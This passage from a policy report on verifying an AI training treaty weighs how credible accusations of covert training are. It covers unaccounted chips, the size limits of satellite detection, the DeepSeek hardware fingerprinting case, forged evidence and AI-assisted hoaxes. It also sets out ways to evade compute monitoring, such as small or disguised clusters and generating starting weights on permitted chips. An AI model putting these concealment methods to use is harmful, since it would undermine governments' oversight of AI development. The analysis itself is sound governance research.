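Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sites have an unexplained flag this month. A liar who knew nothing about the flags would name one of those 20 sites 2% of the time. An honest insider at a guilty site would name a flagged site perhaps 90% of the time. When an accusation names a flagged site, a verifier might therefore multiply the odds of guilt by 45, raising its probability in the earlier example from 24% to about 93%.

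If a rival had seen the list of flagged sites before making its accusation, it would have named one of them deliberately. The match would then not be evidence of training, and suspicion should stay close to 24%. Even if the accused state were innocent and the meter worked as designed, the verifier could reach the wrong conclusion because it did not know the accuser had seen the list.

A rival might have little trouble getting the list, because the draft treaty's technical body would probably have to share the flags with the United States and China. Officials in either country could learn of a flag before the accused state did.

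A rival without the list could still improve its chances of a match by keeping the story vague. If the insider names one site and one week, the probability that the daily test flagged that site by chance during that week is less than 1%. If the insider says only that the run took place at one of ten sites during a three-month period, the probability of a chance match is about 59%. A verifier should therefore give little weight to a match with a vague story. It could also keep its flags secret until it has taken down the insider's full account, and record whether the flag or the account came first.

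The accused state's best reply to a flag is to rerun the work it recorded for that period, if it kept records. Otherwise it could run the suspected program again in front of inspectors and demonstrate that it produces the same rhythm. This would show that the signal has an innocent explanation, but the inspectors would still have to decide whether that program was running at the time.

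## Whether a state can show that it has no hidden computing

A state cannot use stored hashes or power meters to refute a planted report of covert training in a building it never declared. It would have to show that it had no hidden computing there or anywhere else. How hard that is depends mainly on how many chips are unaccounted for and how few a violation would require.

### Chips that nobody can place

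In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of an AI treaty to fail as its limits become stricter. They expect governments to be able to monitor declared chips and track newly made ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten start their estimate from a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

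A million chips is about 5% of the total, but it would fill 500 warehouses like the one in the cooling contractor's story. Since nobody knows which countries the chips are in, an accuser can claim that 2,000 of them are in whichever country they accuse.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered about 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. Epoch AI warns that the map may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and that even a well-studied site may have unknown users.

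Sales records can mislead too. Epoch AI also estimates that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination, according to the Ukrainian news report *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026). If a Malaysian company bought a chip and quietly passed it on, a count of owners could still record that chip as traced. The true number of misplaced chips may therefore be well above a million. Even a government with no secret programme may be unable to say where the smuggled chips on its territory are.

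If governments tracked new chips from the factory, as Shavit proposes, the number of chips whose location is unknown would stop growing. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because the industry is concentrated. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking worked from the day a treaty began, later accusers could point only to chips that were already missing. Those chips would gradually break down, although better training methods would make the surviving ones more useful.

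### What satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect clusters only above about 10 MW, the power that roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. A cluster of that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but satellites can recognise it by its cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings of that size have. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside.

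The 10 MW figure comes from one small test. Joshua Clymer built software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence of a hard limit, since software that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. This uncertainty could also help an accuser, because a government can claim that its secret satellites saw something no civilian analyst could have seen.

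The test also involved no deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can fully rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators try to conceal them, though they consider a cluster of 100,000 difficult to hide.

Satellite images are more useful when an accusation names a place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary optical images are good for following the construction of data centres, but poorly suited to finding ones whose locations are unknown. In one case study, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed unfinished foundations.

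An accused state could use archived satellite images to show that an alleged campus was an empty field in the month in question. Foreign companies hold these images and took them before the accusation, so they avoid the main weakness of records that a government assembles afterwards. The images would be of little help with the contractor's warehouse, because installing 2,000 chips in an existing building might not change anything a satellite can see.

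Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a customer drawing 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do that too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The bill for a cluster drawing 1 MW or less would look much like the bills of many ordinary businesses.

### How the treaty's limit changes the number of possible sites

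Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, slightly more than an H100's peak, and that training uses 40% of that speed. Then 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

Under these more cautious assumptions, 2,000 H100s would need about two weeks to reach the draft treaty's ceiling, compared with under six days in the earlier estimate. The contractor's one-week run would therefore reach only half the ceiling. The story would still describe a violation, because the draft does not allow an undeclared cluster of that size.

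Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling on training, and the highest ceiling is 1,000 times the lowest. The table uses the same assumptions about speed and assumes that each chip draws about 1 kilowatt.

| Ceiling on a training run | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | Power | How easily outsiders could find the site |
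|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | Two | About 960,000 | 960 MW | Very hard to hide; would need almost every unaccounted chip |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | About 96,000 | 96 MW | Visible unless the operator went to great lengths |
| 10^25 FLOP | One | About 9,600 | 10 MW | At the edge of what satellites reliably find |
| 10^24 FLOP | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | About 960 | 1 MW | Looks like many commercial buildings |

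The lower the ceiling, the more places a false accuser can plausibly name. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An accuser can also name buildings that nobody calls data centres, so the real number of candidates is much larger. Operators could also use fewer chips for longer, since about 320 would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

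Inspecting every possible site would take far longer than naming one. If a country had 1,000 buildings that could hold a cluster of this size, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all at the draft treaty's usual limit of 20 challenge inspections a year. The country could invite more inspectors, but the accuser could still say that it had moved the chips to a building they had already cleared.

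High ceilings avoid much of this problem but may permit the models that negotiators most want to stop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A treaty would need a ceiling below 5 × 10^25 operations to cover a model trained with that many. A cluster of 16,000 H100s could do such a run in 90 days, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately hidden site of that size.

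Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Analysts could make the same mistake about a rival's model and wrongly conclude that the rival's declared chips could not have produced it.

### Underwater sites and small experiments

An accuser might claim that a hidden data center is on the seabed, where nobody could easily visit it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. Cables would supply power and cold water would provide cooling, but repairs would be much harder than on land. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging or cleaning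 a part, which they could not do inside a sealed capsule. Teague and colleagues think that only a rich state could overcome this, by installing many spare parts and accepting high costs and long delays.

They also think that outsiders would struggle to detect a finished site by its heat, except in shallow, calm water, and would do only slightly better by listening for it. Construction would be easier to notice because only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and therefore comparable pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions.

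A state falsely accused of running a giant underwater cluster could therefore respond with ship tracks and images of its shipyards. A claim about 2,000 underwater chips would be harder to dismiss, because the Chinese company Highlander already runs a partly submerged data centre near Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026, about what 2,000 H100s would need. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or ones that look like ordinary industry. A rival inventing a claim would probably agree and say the chips were in a warehouse.

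The draft treaty also bans research that would make training more efficient, and some of that research would need very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance and cites a study of the improved methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". At the speed assumed above, eight H100s would finish that much work in under four days. The draft treaty lets anyone own that many chips without declaring them, so even a complete inventory of a country's large clusters could not refute an accusation of secret research.

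The accused state could argue that a programme that kept producing real advances would probably outgrow eight chips. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ones. But an accuser does not have to allege an advance, because the research itself would be the violation.

Most of the checks Scher lists for covert projects depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, intelligence work and lie detection. Scher notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. A search could find a guilty researcher's notes, but an innocent researcher would have no notes to show, so the verifier would have to choose between the accuser's word and the researcher's.

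Scher suggests sting operations under such a treaty, in which officials pose as a covert project to see who will join. These could make false reports more common, because a researcher who turned down the offer might sincerely report a project that never existed. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. That could make false reports more believable, because an insider could claim that only two or three people knew about the project, leaving the verifier few colleagues to question.

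### The accusations against DeepSeek

The closest real test is the case of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of V3. Since January 2025, American officials and others have accused it of using chips that it did not disclose or that American export rules bar from China. The case involves a company and one country's trade controls rather than a state and a treaty. But anyone judging the accusations has had to work out what hardware a secretive developer used, where it was and how it got there, as a treaty verifier would.

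DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering documents, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which the rules barred.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025) reported no technical evidence that the company had evaded the controls. Its analysts calculated that DeepSeek's methods could have achieved its results on the hardware it named, but they could not confirm that it had used that hardware. They described the difficulty of inferring a model's chips from its performance as a gap in American capability.

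A more specific accusation followed in December 2025, when the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

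In February 2026, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming V4 model on Blackwells, newer Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. According to Particle.news' summary, *DeepSeek Withholds New AI Model From U.S. Chipmakers*, the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and DeepSeek might strip out technical markers. That warning would have explained any failure by investigators to find evidence in the published model. Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026) notes that neither Reuters nor the administration explained how DeepSeek had obtained the chips or how American intelligence knew.

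The technical report for DeepSeek's V4, released in April, did not name the chips used for training, though the report for V3 had, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. A company that had broken the rules would have reason to leave out this information, but so would a company that expected trouble whatever it disclosed.

The first technical evidence appeared on 12 November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, a chip fills the model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of this pattern survive in the finished model. Will DePue, who leads the research group, recovered the traces from published models and searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings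 and chip layouts for ones that reproduced them.

Both versions of V4 matched Blackwells. With that many combinations, chance alone might produce a match about 8 standard deviations above the ordinary level. For each of the six models that matched Blackwells, which came from four Chinese companies, the best evidence was at least 49 standard deviations above that level. The method also agreed with the developer's account for all 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used. For the smaller version of V4, DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwells and ruled out the only known alternative, specially configured AMD chips.

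This strongly supports part of what the official said in February. DePue cautions that it does not show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. It also cannot resolve the first accusation, because H800s and H100s leave the same fingerprint.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 on barred H100s | Unresolved; the fingerprint fits H100s and the declared H800s equally well |
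| DeepSeek owned about 50,000 H100s | Unresolved; a published model does not show how many chips its maker owns |
| DeepSeek created V4's starting numbers on Blackwells | Strong technical evidence |
| Blackwells also did V4's training | Likely but unproven |
| The Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia | Unresolved; no public evidence supports the official's statement |
| Smugglers brought the chips into China | Unresolved; officials and The Information allege it, and Nvidia said it had seen no evidence |

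DeepSeek could have used Blackwells without smuggling any. American rules restrict where companies ship chips, so a Chinese firm can use the internet to rent Blackwells located in a third country such as Malaysia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reports that American officials worried that Chinese companies had bought the chips through overseas subsidiaries. Under an AI treaty, a state accused of covert training might similarly have to account for the computing that its companies rented abroad as well as the chips on its own territory, and it would need help from foreign data-centre operators.

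The fingerprint worked only because DeepSeek published its model. A state secretly training a forbidden model would not publish it, and an innocent state would have no model to publish. DePue's estimates also show how small a serious training run can be. The larger version of V4 probably needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. Even at 2 kilowatts a chip, 2,500 chips would draw 5 MW, half the level at which Clymer's software became reliable.

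The method can help a developer answer an accusation about a particular model. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies had fingerprints matching Nvidia's older generation of chips. If a rival accused one of these companies of training its model on Blackwells, the fingerprint would count against the claim. It would not rule out the use of Blackwells to train another, unpublished model. The fingerprint will also become less persuasive now that developers know about the method, because a cheat could generate the starting numbers on a permitted chip and then train on a forbidden one.

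### The Beijing military complex

DeepSeek's critics had a published model to examine, but Webster had nothing comparable to test in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. Webster, who edits the China-Russia Report newsletter but was writing in a personal capacity, suspects that a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing may be cover for such a program. Bakari's *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* describes a 1,500-acre site, ten times the size of the Pentagon, that military experts expect to replace an existing command centre.

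Webster argues that the complex could also conceal a huge data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The complex has room for one, heavy security would seem normal there, and there are signs of underground construction, which satellites cannot see into. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Webster acknowledges that a preliminary, non-specialist review found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities at this time", but adds that a Chinese leadership committed to such a programme "would seek to conceal any evidence".

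Webster's wording is cautious, and nobody has shown whether the complex contains a secret AI programme. Both remarks about evidence are also reasonable on their own, since a guilty government would try to hide the site. The difficulty is how much weight to give the lack of evidence. An analyst who starts with a 5% suspicion and finds nothing should drop to about 2.6% if a hidden campus would leave public traces half the time, but stay at 5% if concealment always works. Assuming perfect concealment therefore means that no outside search can help the accused.

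A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to conceal completely. It would need 150 to 200 MW, by the estimate Teague and colleagues use, so analysts could look for new substations. They could also compare winter thermal images of the lake from before and after construction. The lake might be a poor place to hide the heat, because Teague and colleagues think thermal imaging has the best chance of working on shallow, calm water. Finding neither new substations nor warmer water would make a cluster of that size much less likely, but would be only weak evidence against one with 2,000 chips.

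China would be unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to a military headquarters, but it could offer to let them measure, from outside the fence, how much electricity enters the site. That measurement would put an upper limit on the number of chips running inside, provided the inspectors could also confirm that the site had no large generators of its own.

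## What it costs to invent a convincing insider and to expose one

Webster's suspicion about the Beijing complex rests on its size, its secrecy and the way it is being built, and no inside witness supports it. A rival that supplied a fake witness would turn the suspicion into an accusation, but would also give investigators a person to question and a story to check. In the payoff formula, the cost of producing a report mattered far less than the chance of exposure, so the price of a forged badge matters less than how well the story holds up under questioning.

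No AI treaty is in force, so nobody has planted a fake insider to claim a violation of one. The closest evidence comes from a study of real whistleblowers, forged uranium documents, a food delivery hoax and the reaction to an AI researcher's resignation.

### What real insiders bring

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they accused, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% also understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The cooling contractor, who saw a room full of chips and inferred the rest, would have been unusual in this group.

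Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their own organisation, though at least 83% eventually went to outsiders. An honest insider may therefore have an old email to a manager, or a colleague who remembers the complaint. An assessor should look for such evidence but not require it, because an engineer on a secret state project might go to prison for complaining internally.

A late report shouldn't count against a witness either. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which typically lasted about three years. That is prompt for corporate fraud, but a 2,000-chip training run could finish in a week or two. An honest insider might speak up months after the chips were switched to other work, and a liar could claim to have waited just as long.

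Motives are an even weaker guide. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases, but also a grudge in at least a third and a financial motive in 27%. A resentful witness who asks about rewards may well be telling the truth. A troubled conscience is also believable in the AI industry. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, former case officer Mulligan advises American spies that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about their work. A rival's false witness could easily claim the same doubts.

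Beri and Baker included only whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so their sample has no liars for comparison. It describes honest insiders, and particularly famous ones, but cannot show how many false insiders would fit the same description.

### What an assessor would ask

An assessor who received the contractor's story would want to answer at least five questions. The ratings below are judgements, because nobody has measured them for AI laboratories.

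| Question | How hard it is to fake | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Easy on a screen, much harder over several meetings in person | Easy with a real name, very hard if the person stays anonymous |
| Did they work there? | Hard if other people's records have to agree | Hard without alerting the employer |
| Are the documents genuine? | Easy to make them look right, harder to get every particular right | Quick with genuine samples to compare, slow without them |
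| Do the details of the site and hardware fit? | Easy for public facts, hard for facts that must match deliveries, power records and images | Manageable for a named place and week, impossible for an unnamed one |
| Who else saw it? | Hard, because every extra witness has to keep to the same story | Manageable if the witnesses are abroad, hard if the accused state controls access to them |

An insider's employment is awkward to check because the employer may be the accused government or a company that answers to it. Asking the employer about one engineer could reveal who had talked. Beri and Baker found that between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. An innocent government could volunteer its staff lists, but a sceptic would expect a guilty one to remove the name first. Records held abroad, such as a degree or a visa, may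 confirm that the person exists and has the right training, but not what they worked on.

A rival could avoid the problem by recruiting someone who really works at the laboratory. The recruit's identity and employment could then be confirmed, and only the story would be false. This is probably the most convincing kind of planted insider, but it is difficult and risky to arrange, because the rival has to find, approach and trust an employee who could report the attempt to their own government.

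Details of the site best support a witness's account when an outsider could not have known them and the assessor can confirm them. Even then, correct details show only that someone had good information. A rival's intelligence service might have learned the layout of a data centre from its own spies or satellites and passed it to the witness. Deceivers have long mixed true material with false. When Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the 2017 French presidential vote, the authentic emails made the forged ones more believable.

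### Why detail is dangerous for a liar

A vague invented report is hard to disprove but not very convincing. Naming a specific building, week or supplier makes it more persuasive, but only if that detail survives checking.

Suppose an honest insider's detail passes a check 95% of the time, allowing for mistakes and faulty records, while an invented detail passes 60% of the time. Suppose also that the checks are independent and that the report has already raised suspicion to 24%, as in the earlier example.

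| Details checked | Chance an invented report passes every check | Chance an honest report does | Suspicion if every check is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 33% |
| 5 | 8% | 77% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 97% |

A liar who offers ten checkable details will almost certainly fail on at least one, while offering none avoids that risk but leaves the verifier's estimate at 24%. The third column shows that 40% of honest reports would also fail at least one of ten checks, so a single error should prompt further questions instead of ending the inquiry.

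These results depend mostly on the assumption that an invented report has a 60% chance of passing each check. Checking helps most against careless liars, because a well-informed intelligence service might raise that chance to 90% by building the story around real buildings and deliveries. Roughly half of invented reports would then pass five or six checks in a row, and passing five would raise suspicion of covert training to only about 29%.

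A government can also make a claim without citing an insider. The American official who said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia did not explain how the government knew, so outsiders had little to test.

### The forged uranium documents

The best-documented case of a forgery exposed by its details concerns Iraq. In early 2003 the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency copies of letters that appeared to record a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. On 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council in a statement titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the documents were not authentic. His staff had compared their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence obtained from Niger's government.

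The forged papers about Niger's uranium contained basic mistakes. According to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003), a letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another letter, supposedly from Niger's president, had an obviously fake signature, and a senior IAEA official said that someone using Google could have spotted the errors in its text. CNN (2003) reported that one document used the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s. The deal for 500 tons of uranium was also implausible, because a French company controlled both of Niger's mines and had already sold their whole output to power companies in France, Japan and Spain.

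Prospect reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency's team needed only a few hours to recognise the forgery, but the agency had waited about five months for the documents. It first asked for them in September 2002. That October, an Italian magazine journalist gave copies to the American embassy in Rome, according to the chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*, declassified for a later court case. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication. The State Department offered the CIA copies, but the CIA did not press for them. In mid-January 2003, State Department analysts warned the CIA that they suspected forgery. On 28 January, President Bush told Congress that Britain had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency received the documents in early February and sent Washington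 its analysis on 3 March.

The check took hours but was delayed for months, and the invasion began on 20 March, less than two weeks after ElBaradei's statement. The documents were only one part of the American case for war, but a state facing a planted report could suffer in the same way if the accuser kept the originals. Translations were a poor substitute because, according to the chronology, they did not preserve the originals' errors of format and grammar, which were the main forensic clues.

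The apparent corroboration was also weak. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had its own information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq nuclear verification office, explained that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents. A planted AI report could gain false support in the same way if it reached several intelligence services separately.

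The chronology also describes a claim much like the contractor's. That November, two sources told American naval investigators that barrels of uranium bound for Iraq were in the port of Cotonou, in Benin. In February an American official examined the warehouses and found cotton. Because the sources had named a place, one visit was enough to undermine the story, although anyone determined to believe it could say that the barrels had moved.

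Vaguer claims lasted longer, because an accused state that exposes a forgery refutes only that document. Britain's published dossier had said only that Iraq sought uranium from an unnamed African country, which gave investigators no document to examine. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called the Niger papers forged and the specific allegations unfounded, but added that this did not prove Iraq had never sought to import uranium.

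The agency also did not learn who had made the papers. In the formula, e is the chance that someone exposes the sponsor, and investigators can disprove a story without getting any closer to identifying the sponsor.

### The food-delivery hoax of January 2026

In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food-delivery company of cheating its drivers. The user alleged that the company used a "desperation score" to steer the worst-paid orders to the drivers who needed money most. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot on X drew more than 36 million views, according to Casey Newton's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* in Platformer.

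Newton contacted the author, who sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and, the next morning, an 18-page technical paper marked confidential. The paper was full of charts and formulas, and Newton admits it was convincing at first. Newton estimates that AI tools could produce a paper like this in minutes and the badge in seconds. Forging them would once have taken so long that the effort would have made them credible.

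Most of the signs that gave the hoax away took little expertise to spot. The paper supported every allegation in the original post, including ones that had no place in a technical document. The author's private messages contained spelling mistakes that the post did not. The author offered no colleagues who could help explain the paper when asked. Newton then uploaded the badge to Google's Gemini, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated images. The check indicated that Google's AI had made or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a real name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and later deleted the account.

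A former ride-sharing engineer also told Newton that companies record experiments in narrow papers and do not write out plans to exploit people this way. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* adds that the post's author sent The Verge a badge too, which read "Uber Eats" where a real one would read "Uber". Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied the allegations.

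This hoax was a weak test of what a state could do. The hoaxer was probably a prankster, used a tool that watermarks its images and gave up at the first request for a name. An intelligence service could use software that adds no watermark and send someone prepared to meet investigators. But a state's witness would find the question about colleagues as hard to answer as the hoaxer did, and AI made it no easier.

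Even this amateur effort worked for a while. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets lent the claims credibility before journalists exposed them. As with the Niger papers, the author was not caught, and Newton did not learn who it was or why they did it.

### Sorting a flood of reports

A verifier would usually have more than one report to study. The SEC, the American securities regulator, runs the best-known whistleblower programme. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. Most tips that earn no award are not lies, but staff still have to read them. By one estimate, 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, so each would have to deal with about 500 to 830 a year, or two or three every working day.

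Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage to compliance as long as they rarely succeed. This is right about the accused, but it leaves out the investigators' time. Suppose an office can properly examine 100 reports a year and receives 100, of which 24 are true. If people use AI tools to send another 900 false reports that look no worse at first glance, and the office picks 100 of the 1,000 at random, it can expect to examine only about two of the true ones. A rival could protect its own covert project by sending such reports, even if investigators rejected every one they examined.

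Anonymity makes it harder to separate true reports from false ones. Beri and Baker recommend letting AI whistleblowers report anonymously, either online or through a lawyer. For a treaty, the lawyer looks like the better route, because a lawyer could check the witness's identity in person while keeping the name from governments. This would remove reports from people who do not exist, but it would not stop a recruited employee from lying.

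### When a real insider is called a plant

Real witnesses become easier to dismiss as people worry more about planted ones. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called the post a "psy-op", meaning a covert campaign to manipulate opinion. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, argued that the lack of similar groups in China showed the campaign behind such warnings was manufactured.

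Coxon, whose name and employer were public, would pass most of the tests in the table above. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon also gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Such a sacrifice is good evidence against a selfish motive but weaker evidence against a hidden sponsor, who could make up the loss.

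Coxon was giving a view about where the industry was heading and did not tell Axios of any instance in which Anthropic had compromised safety to stay ahead of competitors. Unlike a treaty accusation, this left no site to inspect, so the argument quickly turned to who might be behind Coxon, who could not prove that nobody was. An insider accused of being a plant has to prove a negative, as does a state accused of covert training.

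Siegel leaves open whether the charges are true and describes Chinese commentators making similar ones. The state-owned Global Times said American calls to slow AI had a "hidden agenda" of holding back China. Siegel also recalls President Reagan's 1982 claim that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement. A Soviet-backed organisation did fund some Western peace groups, but the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said Soviet agents had had no significant influence on the freeze movement.

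Foreign campaigns do exist, which makes the charge plausible. In November 2026 *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had linked Chinese influence operations to American debates over data centres, though this did not show that the operations had changed any votes. Discussing allegations of a Chinese intelligence operation against Nvidia's chief executive, it also pointed out that an allegation's political usefulness does not show that someone fabricated it. This applies equally to insider reports.

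Researchers call the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. Some responses claimed the story was misinformation, either by stressing how hard it had become to know what was true or by blaming the politician's opponents. Both versions raised support for the politician among both supporters and opponents, and did so more than an apology or silence. They worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

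The experiments asked survey participants about politicians caught in scandals. The results may not carry over to a government accused of breaking a treaty, since arms control officials know more than survey participants do. Still, most insider reports would be written accounts with no recording, the kind of evidence that was easiest to dismiss in the experiments. Video was harder to dismiss, but that advantage may have shrunk because the experiments predate the best current video generators.

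In the earlier example, frequent planting reduced the suspicion raised by a report from 24% to about 7%. The same drop occurs if the audience merely believes that planting is frequent. A guilty state could therefore weaken a true report by persuading others that its rivals often invent witnesses, even if no rival ever had.

### Which costs AI tools have changed

AI has made fake evidence much easier to produce. Mulligan writes that convincing fake photographs, videos and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but any fabricator can now make them. A language model can also generate a plausible life story and keep adding consistent details, which few people could do unaided. Checking with an ordinary chatbot would probably have revealed that the foreign minister named in the Niger forgery had left office 11 years earlier, so investigators should not expect the next forger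 to make that mistake.

These savings are small for a government, though. States could already afford forgers, and the asking price for the Niger papers was 15,000 euros. AI makes a bigger difference to individuals and small groups with a grudge, who can now produce material that would once have pointed to a state. A verifier may therefore suspect a rival government when the culprit is a dismissed engineer.

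The effort required for human contact has changed much less. A rival still needs a person who will meet investigators face to face, answer unexpected questions and give the same answers months later. It also needs colleagues who remember that person, and it cannot make a satellite company's old photographs show a building that was not there. Mulligan expects face-to-face meetings to become more valuable because fakes will make anything that arrives electronically less trustworthy.

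Checking is getting easier too, though less reliably. Mulligan cites an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy by studying faces, but expects it to do worse outside the laboratory. If the 475 false reports in the earlier example were all deliberate lies, and verifiers believed only the witnesses who passed such a test, 98% accuracy would raise the share of accepted reports that were true from 24% to about 94%. At 70% accuracy, the share would be about 42%. An employee who sincerely believed a forged memo would pass in either case, so assessors would still have to examine the memo.

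## How accusations against nuclear, chemical and biological treaty parties turned out

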